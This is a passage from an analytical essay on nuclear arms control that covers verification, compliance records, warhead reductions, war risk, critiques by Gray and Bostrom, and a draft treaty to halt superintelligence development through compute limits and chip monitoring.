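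The 2015 Iran deal also fits the argument. It let inspectors monitor civilian nuclear plants closely but gave them no easy access to military bases, where they might have identified targets for a future attack. New START is a harder case. Russia accepted its inspections for nine years, then refused to resume them after invading Ukraine. The war may have made information about Russian bases more sensitive, but Russia also had political reasons to refuse.

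Coe and Vaynman suggest that the trade-off should ease if both sides trust a third party to inspect, if sensors improve, or if both countries have open societies. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how easily an inspected state can lose trust in a third party. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that sensors can help a rival gather military secrets as well as check compliance.

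### What governments wanted from the treaties

Inspection cannot explain the whole record of compliance. SORT only recorded cuts that both sides had already planned. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay by John Maurer, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and argues that Nixon's government pursued several of them at once in the ABM Treaty. Cameron stresses the superpowers' shared interest in preserving their dominance. On either view, governments mostly complied because the treaties served their existing aims, and reciprocity mattered when those aims weakened.

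Governments' aims change, and their rivals cannot always tell. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, builds on her earlier work with Coe to argue that political upheaval can create an opening for a treaty. If a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader or a domestic crisis lowers that figure to 50 per cent, an agreement may be worth the risk, though only with strict monitoring. In 1987, American officials were unsure whether Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were studying how far Reagan's troubles at home had weakened him. The INF Treaty came out of this uncertainty. But political upheaval is common and usually produces no treaty, so it can be at most one of several conditions for an agreement.

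Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. So whether arms control is "rare" depends partly on which agreements one counts, though arms races without any agreed limits have been more common.

The number of countries matters too. Axelrod and Robert Keohane list it alongside shared interests and the prospect of future dealings in their 1985 essay *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. The United States could answer a Soviet violation of SALT by building more missiles. But the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hardly punish North Korea by building bombs themselves, so they have to agree on sanctions, and some of them trade with the violator or protect it.

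### Exit clauses and private complaints

The right to leave a treaty on a few months' notice gives governments less reason to cheat in secret or refuse to sign. A country that gives notice also loses the *k* rounds of hidden advantage that secret cheating would give it, because its rival can start to prepare at once.

The faster a departing country can build what the treaty banned, the less protection a notice period provides. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which was ample because a nationwide missile defence would have taken many years to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months' notice provides much less protection, because a well-prepared country with plutonium metal could make bomb parts within days. North Korea in effect gave only one day's notice.

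Private commissions such as the one for SALT helped governments avoid acting on false alarms. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on another reason for discretion, which is that publishing evidence of cheating may make other countries less willing to comply or make the cheat harder to catch next time.

The commissions could help a government back down quietly only if it was already willing to. They settled several disputes in the 1970s, when both governments valued SALT more than the activities in question, but failed to resolve the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile.

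### Senators and scientists

In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote on it. New START would have failed if seven of its 71 supporters had switched sides. Negotiators prepare for such votes. Baker quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, as saying that verifying New START did not require data from missile tests, but that some senators were determined to have it because it had been so important in START I.

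Such demands show that governments do not decide how much verification is enough on technical grounds alone. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) makes this point using Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that cheats could muffle tests in large cavities, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties of doing so. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that domestic politics is a problem only because the trade-off stops each country from accepting inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Their argument cannot explain why Carter shelved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

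Domestic approval has been a stronger barrier to joining treaties than to leaving them. The Senate kept the United States out of SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but Presidents Bush and Trump withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote.

Scientists sometimes helped governments see that a limit was worth having or that they could verify it. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how the idea of nuclear arms control spread from a small group of American strategists and scientists to officials in Washington and later in Moscow. Matthew Evangelista studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including those at the Pugwash conferences, and argued that these contacts influenced Soviet policy when the scientists had access to top leaders. In 1986, for example, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group set up seismometers near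 the main Soviet test site, although the two governments had no agreement allowing this.

These networks may have helped change Soviet minds about missile defence after 1967, but fear of American technology could also explain the change. Their effect on verification is clearer. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators built into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley notes that this technical work came before the political agreement.

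### How often the checks worked

Baker's comparison of verification systems finds that the strongest type in each field had no known major failure, while weaker ones missed important violations.

| System | Known tests of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards without the Additional Protocol | Secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | Safeguards missed them |
| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared nuclear activities in Iran | Inspectors found traces but could not establish the details |
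| Satellites and other national technical means alone | Several American and Soviet accusations | Often ambiguous |
| INF, START I and New START systems | One serious accusation, over the 9M729 | American intelligence detected the missile |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty sensor network | Six North Korean tests | The network detected all six |

Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired them while still a member. Baker also finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. Iraq's crash effort of 1990 comes close to an exception, because Iraq planned to use declared reactor fuel.

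The strong systems have faced so few known attempts that their perfect record is weak evidence of reliability. A system with only a 70 per cent chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Baker's study also dates from 2023, before inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The Additional Protocol often leaves questions open for years. In 2021 the IAEA was still looking into possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had a protocol in force alongside full safeguards.

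Two broader analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 people used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

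Tefera and colleagues' analysis is hasty in places. They include SALT in the era of independent inspection, although it had no inspectors. By counting new treaties, they also miss the spread of the Additional Protocol, which states adopted one by one. Still, their main finding is plausible, and it implies that New START and the INF Treaty are unusual examples to generalise from.

In the same sprint, *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how many methods each agreement used, how much inspectors could see, and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Miars and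 colleagues think political conditions explain better than the danger does. They chose the weights themselves, so the scores are less precise than the decimals suggest. The scores also measure what a treaty permits on paper, so New START came second even though its inspections stopped in its tenth year.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention's low score matches its history. It opened for signature in 1972, a month before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the convention created no inspectors. When Britain proposed such a ban in 1968, it said that verification was not technically possible. Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969 because his administration saw little military use for them,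 so it had less reason to insist on checking other countries.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme into the largest in history, much of it under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

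If one round of the game lasts a year, restraint would require a *d* of about 0.95, given the 14 years from 1975 to 1989. Even that figure understates the requirement, because it assumes that the United States would have responded by arming. Washington had given up its biological weapons for good and had no wish to rebuild them. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to fear either early discovery or a response in kind.

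Inspectors might still have missed the programme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out, and the plant may hold valuable commercial secrets. More inspection is therefore needed, but it is also harder to accept. Members of the convention later negotiated a verification protocol, but it failed amid disputes over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

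A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand challenge inspections, but none had taken place by 2021, according to figures cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Governments may hesitate to accuse one another, or the threat of an inspection may be enough to deter cheating.

### The conditions compared

The middle columns of this table are rough judgements from the cases, and some conditions changed during a treaty's life.

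| Treaty | Did the main parties want to keep it? | Could others see a large violation in time? | Could they respond effectively? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes; they could still test underground | Yes, in most cases | Yes, by resuming tests | Held, apart from a suspected test in 1979 that nobody has explained for certain |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most did; a few wanted the bomb | Declared material, usually; hidden plants, often not | Only if enough other states agreed | Held for most members; North Korea left and Iran's case remains open |
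| SALT I Interim Agreement | Yes | Yes, for launchers | Yes, by building more | Ceilings held; the Soviet Union scrapped some launchers late |
| ABM Treaty | Yes at first; the United States later did not | Yes, because large radars took years to build | Yes, with more missiles or defences | Lasted 30 years despite the Krasnoyarsk radar; the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union did not | No | No; the United States had renounced these weapons | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
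| SALT II | Yes, until 1986 | Mostly | Yes, by building more | Both sides broadly observed it for about seven years without ratification |
| INF Treaty, to 2001 | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, by redeploying missiles | Held; both sides destroyed their stocks |
| INF Treaty, later years | Russia did not; American support weakened | Yes, through intelligence | Not well enough to change Russian policy | Russia deployed the 9M729 and the United States withdrew |
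| START I | Yes | Yes | Yes, by keeping or adding weapons | Held until it expired |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Many signatories; several key states never ratified | Yes for large tests, not always for small ones | Yes, by resuming tests | Not in force; no signatory has openly tested since signing |
| SORT | Yes; both already planned cuts | Only roughly | Yes, by keeping more warheads | The United States met the limit early; New START replaced it before the deadline |
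| New START, to 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by loading stored warheads | Held |
| New START, 2022–26 | Russia kept the limits but refused inspections | Launchers, yes; warheads, with less confidence | Yes, but withholding data did not restore inspections | No known large excess; expired without a successor |

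## How far the treaties reduced the risk of nuclear war

People who say that arms control made the world safer may mean that it cut the number of nuclear warheads, made nuclear war less likely, or would have made such a war less destructive. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a treaty can do one of these things without the others. The ABM Treaty, for example, destroyed no warheads, but its supporters valued it for making war less likely.

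### Where the warheads went

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a continually updated online table (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), though another line on the same page gives 12,321. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* also gives 12,187, but two of the same researchers wrote it, so it is not an independent check.

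Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of this fall happened in the 1990s, so they disagree with officials, who often credit recent treaties for it. Declassified figures for the American stockpile show the timing in more detail. They cover warheads in military custody, including those in storage, but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| End of September | US warheads | Events |
|---|---|---|
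| 1989 | 22,217 | The Berlin Wall falls six weeks later |
| 1991 | 19,008 | Bush and Gorbachev have just signed START I |
| 1992 | 13,708 | The Soviet Union has dissolved |
| 1994 | 10,979 | START I takes effect in December |
| 2001 | 10,526 | Both sides meet START I's final limits in December |
| 2007 | 5,709 | George W. Bush has ordered large cuts |
| 2010 | 5,066 | Obama and Medvedev have signed New START |
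| 2023 | 3,748 | Russia has suspended New START |

The United States halved its stockpile before START I took effect. In the seven years it then had to meet the treaty's limits, the stockpile fell by only about 450 warheads, because START I let each side store the warheads it removed. George W. Bush decided on the next large cut, which no treaty required. START I still deserves some credit for the early cuts, since American planners had known its limits since 1991.

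Russia cut its arsenal in large part because its Soviet-era missiles were wearing out and it could not afford to replace them all. When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the treaty's limit of 1,550, which it had seven years to meet.

The treaties probably helped reduce the number of long-range nuclear warheads that each side had ready to fire. The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 such warheads in the late 1980s, and the United States and Russia each have about 1,700 today. The treaties set deadlines for the reduction, and inspectors confirmed it. But nobody can say how much of the reduction would have happened anyway after the Soviet Union collapsed.

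### The pledges of 1991

The fastest cuts came from two speeches. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons (short-range ones meant for use in battle) from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, mines and tactical missile warheads, and to move naval tactical weapons into storage. Yeltsin confirmed and slightly extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992.

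Neither side's promises were legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other's compliance. Even so, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the promises took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service. If the two countries later dismantled all of these, the promises account for nearly 30 per cent of the worldwide fall in nuclear weapons since 1986. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed" and notes that Bush was taking up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier.

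Both governments had urgent reasons to act. An attempted coup in Moscow had just failed, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear weapons on their soil. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as a top Soviet concern. According to a report excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his pledges, which covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, and expected him to ask for American help.

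*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that in the 1990s many former supporters of treaties came to prefer voluntary steps and the Nunn–Lugar programme, because treaties took years to negotiate and ratify. START I took nine years from proposal to signature. But the two governments exchanged their voluntary pledges two months after signing it, when their inspectors had been visiting each other's missile bases for three years. The same exchange seems unlikely in 1983, before those inspections began.

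The lack of inspection has also had a downside. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has 1,794 non-strategic warheads. No treaty has ever limited these warheads, and American inspectors have never counted them.

The world total of nuclear warheads is now falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling retired ones. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available to armed forces rose by 141, to 9,745. That was the ninth consecutive annual rise, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Usable arsenals therefore grew for years while New START was in force, partly because the treaty bound only two of the nine nuclear powers. SIPRI expects new warheads to outpace dismantlement soon,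 which would end the decline in the total.

### Did they make war less likely?

Defenders of arms control argue that it made each side more predictable to the other. In the late 1950s, American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, and the United States planned a large force of its own. Satellite images showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Later treaties gave each side regular figures on the other's forces, so it had less need to build for the worst case. Correcting the 1950s error had not required a treaty, but the treaties protected the satellites and provided information they could not collect.

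Better communication probably helped too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct hotline the next year. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other. Neither agreement limited weapons, but both addressed ways a war might start by mistake.

The treaties had a mixed record of limiting the most dangerous weapons. The INF Treaty removed missiles that could strike within minutes, but SALT allowed the number of warheads to grow, and START II's ban on land-based MIRVs never took effect. Much of the stability that the treaties were meant to protect came from the kinds of weapons the superpowers built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that strategists widely credit this stability to the secure second-strike forces, above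 all missile submarines, that both superpowers had by the mid-1960s, several years before SALT I.

Cameron argues that the early treaties lowered the risk of war in a different way, by settling political disputes. Khrushchev issued ultimatums over West Berlin in 1958 and 1961, partly because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Kennedy's secretary of state thought the Soviet Union might go to war to prevent that. The 1963 test ban made a West German bomb much harder to develop, and the talks produced an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also agreed to keep a large army in West Germany. The superpowers never again came so close to war over Berlin.

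The 1963 test ban is probably the best evidence that a treaty made nuclear war less likely, though other factors also lowered the risk. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had already persuaded him that confrontation was not working, and American troops reassured the West Germans in a way that no test ban could.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have lowered the risk by limiting the number of countries that could start a nuclear war. In the early 1960s McNamara named eight that might soon get the bomb: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Four of them eventually did, though South Africa later gave it up. The nine nuclear powers form 36 possible pairs of opponents, while 20 would form 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but the number of dangerous ones would probably grow too. American guarantees to allies also discouraged proliferation, so the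 treaty was not the only restraint.

No one can test these arguments against a Cold War without treaties, and the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence of how much the treaties reduced the risk. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since SALT I, the world would still have had a 58 per cent chance of avoiding one in the 54 years to 2026. At 0.3 per cent a year, the chance would have been 85 per cent. The superpowers also avoided nuclear war in the 23 years between the first Soviet test and SALT I, despite the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

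### False alarms while treaties were in force

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would begin with more than five missiles and because ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Relations with Washington were very poor at the time, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

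In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack.

The ABM Treaty was in force throughout 1983, both governments were observing the SALT II limits, and the hotline was working. None of this could correct a satellite's error. There were similar scares close to other milestones of arms control:

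- In November 1979, five months after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a training program loaded by mistake showed American officers a massive Soviet attack.
- In August 1991, three weeks after the signing of START I, the plotters of the Moscow coup at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases, according to accounts that Bostrom cites.
- In January 1995, seven weeks after START I took effect, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar crews never got the message.

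The danger of a false alarm depends mainly on how reliable the sensors are and how long leaders have to decide. A country with 100 missiles on alert can start a nuclear war over a false warning, just as one with 1,000 can. The INF Treaty gave leaders more time by removing missiles with very short flight times, but President George H. W. Bush took US bombers off alert by announcement rather than by treaty. About 2,100 warheads are still on high alert.

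A near-accident can also support opposite conclusions. Petrov's case may show that war depended on one man's judgement, or that a system with human checks worked. Bostrom says scholars still dispute how close the superpowers came to war, and that some think the world survived only through a good deal of luck.

### How destructive a war would still be

A war fought with today's forces would probably kill fewer people than one in 1986. Deployed warheads have fallen by more than 80 per cent, but the death toll would fall by less, because an attacker with fewer weapons can still aim them at the largest cities. Hitting each of the other side's 200 largest cities with two warheads would take 400, less than a quarter of what either the United States or Russia deploys. The reductions would mainly spare smaller towns, military sites and countries that were lower on the target lists.

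Fires might cause more deaths than the explosions. Some climate models suggest that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cause famine worldwide, though researchers disagree about how much of the smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. If the models that predict famine are right, the remaining arsenals could still exceed that threshold.

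In a crisis that lasted for months, each side could also load some of its stored warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has 1,930 warheads in storage and Russia has 2,604.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control had never worked and never could. According to a summary of the book on LibraryCat, his "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Friendly states can easily agree to limits but have little need for them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) gives the example that the United States neither wants nor needs such treaties with Britain and France.

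On this view, hostility causes the weapons, and a treaty limits the weapons without removing the hostility. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks that American negotiators wrongly assume their opponents want stability. He argues that China and Russia are building up their forces to change the world order, so they have no reason to accept limits that preserve it. He cites the ABM Treaty as a warning. American officials had hoped that leaving cities undefended would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more offensive missiles, but its greatest build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. He supports continued talks with Moscow and Beijing, but not negotiations. NIPP, where he is vice president, was still recommending Gray's work in August 2026.

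Several treaties fit Gray's paradox. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I when the Cold War was almost over, and New START's inspections stopped for good when the war in Ukraine made them more valuable. SALT I and the test ban fit less well. Nixon signed SALT I less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using, and the test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis. These governments were bitter rivals, but they shared a strong interest in not being destroyed. The paradox gives too little weight to that combination, which was the basis of Schelling's theory.

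Gray's supporters can answer that the treaties of 1963 and 1972 were possible only because they did not limit the most important competition. This is partly true, but no evidence could count against their view if they treat every failed negotiation as proof that arms control is impossible and every successful treaty as proof that it was unnecessary. A better test is whether a treaty restrained anyone after relations broke down. Russia apparently stayed at or near New START's warhead limit for almost four years after it invaded Ukraine, with no inspectors present. This suggests that limits can have some value even when relations are hostile, although Russia may not have wanted to build more anyway.

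Trachtenberg's account of the ABM Treaty has a similar weakness. The Soviet build-up followed the treaty, but that does not mean the treaty caused it or failed to moderate it. An American missile defence would have given Moscow another reason to add warheads.

Bauer, writing about conventional weapons, also accepts that the record is mixed but argues that arms control remains useful. Arms control includes information exchanges and confidence-building measures, which can be worthwhile even when neither side will give up any weapons.

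### Competition under the ceilings

The political scientist Brendan Green accepts that the superpowers signed treaties for serious reasons, but argues that they also used the treaties to compete. According to Cameron's summary of research by Green and Austin Long, some American officials in the 1970s hoped that more accurate weapons would let the United States limit the damage it suffered in a nuclear war. They also thought that the nuclear balance would influence allies and the Soviet Union even when both superpowers had far more warheads than they needed.

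SALT I suited this strategy because it capped launchers but put few limits on technology, where the United States was ahead. The Nixon administration went on developing the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Kennedy's officials had made a similar calculation in 1963, when McNamara told the Senate that the test ban might increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing.

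This argument is harder to answer than Gray's, because it explains why the treaties and an arms race happened at the same time. It also weakens the claim that the treaties produced stability. If American officials believed they might destroy much of the Soviet force before it could retaliate, they had not accepted mutual vulnerability, even though the ABM Treaty implied that they had. Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about those weapons.

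Cameron replies that the competition helped preserve the wider settlement. New American weapons reassured allies that the United States would defend them, so those allies had less reason to build their own. The weapons also won over senators who might have rejected the treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* likewise argues that successful agreements served several aims at once, and warns against treating negotiations as proof that two states are becoming more cooperative.

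Defenders of the treaties can also point out that without ceilings, the superpowers might have competed in numbers as well as technology. In the 1967 speech that gave Miller and Arbatov's *Mad Momentum Redux?* its title, McNamara warned of a "mad momentum" behind nuclear weapons, in which there is pressure to deploy any system that works. The ceilings did restrain that pressure in some areas, such as missile defence. But the accurate MIRVed missiles they did not restrict were among the most dangerous weapons in a crisis, so Green's objection weakens the claim that the treaties improved stability more than the claim that they limited numbers.

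### A small risk every year

Even if the treaties worked as well as their defenders say, they did not eliminate the risk of nuclear war. If the chance of war is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative because nobody can measure the real one.

| Chance of war each year | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
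|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.3% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Suppose that treaties cut the risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent. The chance of a war within 50 years would fall from 39 to 14 per cent, which would be a major achievement. But at 0.3 per cent a year, the chance would still reach 39 per cent after about 167 years. Such treaties would give the world more time, but if nothing else changed, a war would eventually become more likely than not.

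The calculation depends heavily on its assumption that the annual risk stays constant. If the annual risk began at 1 per cent and fell by 5 per cent each year, the chance of a war ever occurring would be only about 18 per cent. A series of treaties could therefore be enough if each one lowered the risk further and the gains lasted. The recent record is discouraging, since New START expired without a successor and usable arsenals are growing.

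### Bostrom's case for stronger global governance

Bostrom thinks such partial success may not be good enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis states that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve the gravest disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

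Nuclear weapons were not quite a black ball, partly because they are hard to make and because submarines can hide. Bostrom suggests that if submarines had been easy to track, warheads more fragile and missile launches hard to detect, neither side could have counted on being able to retaliate, and fear might have pushed one to strike first. He thinks biological weapons, drone swarms or artificial intelligence might one day create such a situation.

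Bostrom treats the Cold War as evidence that states would handle this type of danger badly. Both superpowers knew they could be destroyed at any time. They could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A harder problem might also leave less time, and treaties can take decades to negotiate. Bostrom concludes that only effective global governance could reliably protect the world against such dangers. An international institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some weapons to deter states from rearming, much as Russell wanted in 1945.

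Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents the danger as one reason for stronger global governance but does not claim that it outweighs the reasons against. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

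### Unreachable, tyrannical or a cause of war

The simplest objection is that states will not create such an authority. Bostrom says that once effective global governance exists, the solution to a nuclear rivalry is "trivial", because the authority can ban the weapons. But to set up the authority, the great powers would have to solve a harder version of the same problem. Governments that could not agree to extend a limit of 1,550 warheads for another year would have to agree to give up all their warheads. Bostrom's warning about how long agreements take applies more to a world government than to a treaty.

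A world government strong enough to disarm every state would also be strong enough to oppress everyone, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, there would be no rival state to show that people could live differently, and nowhere to escape to. If a world government had a 0.3 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance would be 14 per cent over 50 years and 45 per cent over 200. It would then have replaced the slowly growing risk of war with a slowly growing risk of tyranny, and which is worse depends on how bad each would be.

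The attempt to create a world authority might start a war. Russell accepted that risk in 1945, but an attempt to force disarmament on today's Russia or China could lead to nuclear war. Even a voluntary transition would leave some states vulnerable partway through, as the plans of 1946 would have done. A world government would not abolish war either. Countries with effective governments have had terrible civil wars, and a faction that seized the authority's weapons could start a nuclear one. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade.

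These objections are strongest against a single government with authority over everything, but Bostrom's argument requires only a reliable way to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree, and a treaty with automatic inspections is already a small step away from anarchy. Letting an outside body punish a great power for refusing inspectors would be a much larger step, which no nuclear treaty has taken.

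## A draft AI treaty and how its limits would be verified

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to threaten human survival, published a draft treaty to halt its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 articles and explained which earlier treaties contain similar provisions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the halt to last until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign in 2025, but the text is specific enough to compare with SALT, INF and START clause by clause.

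### A council of two and its limits

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The amount of arithmetic this takes, called compute and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they set compute thresholds because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

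| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Any training | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

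The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that threshold by accident.

The ceiling on training is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Three others state a ceiling, one of 10²⁵ FLOP and two of 10²⁷. It is not surprising that the ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand, since nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

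An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members and others joining later. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring, and either council member could veto its decisions. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

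### Clauses from the nuclear treaties

| Source | What the draft takes from it |
|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Each party may use national technical means; the others may not interfere or conceal deliberately |
| INF Treaty | Continuous monitoring of missile factories becomes monitoring of chip factories |
| START I | The exchange of site locations and diagrams becomes the register of chip clusters |
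| START I | Shared data from missile tests becomes a model for shared records of what chips compute |
| START I | The ban on basing ICBMs at space-launch sites becomes a rule to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible |
| INF and START treaties | The parties verify for themselves, so the United States and China each run their own checks alongside the technical body |

Scher and colleagues also cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests as a precedent for a numerical ceiling. They borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, a party would have to open a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. They describe INF and START I as having similar inspections, but inspectors under those treaties could visit only listed sites, so the draft goes further than either.

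Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the council, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The two governments whose cheating would matter most would therefore be the hardest to inspect by surprise. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto.

### Enforcement by the parties

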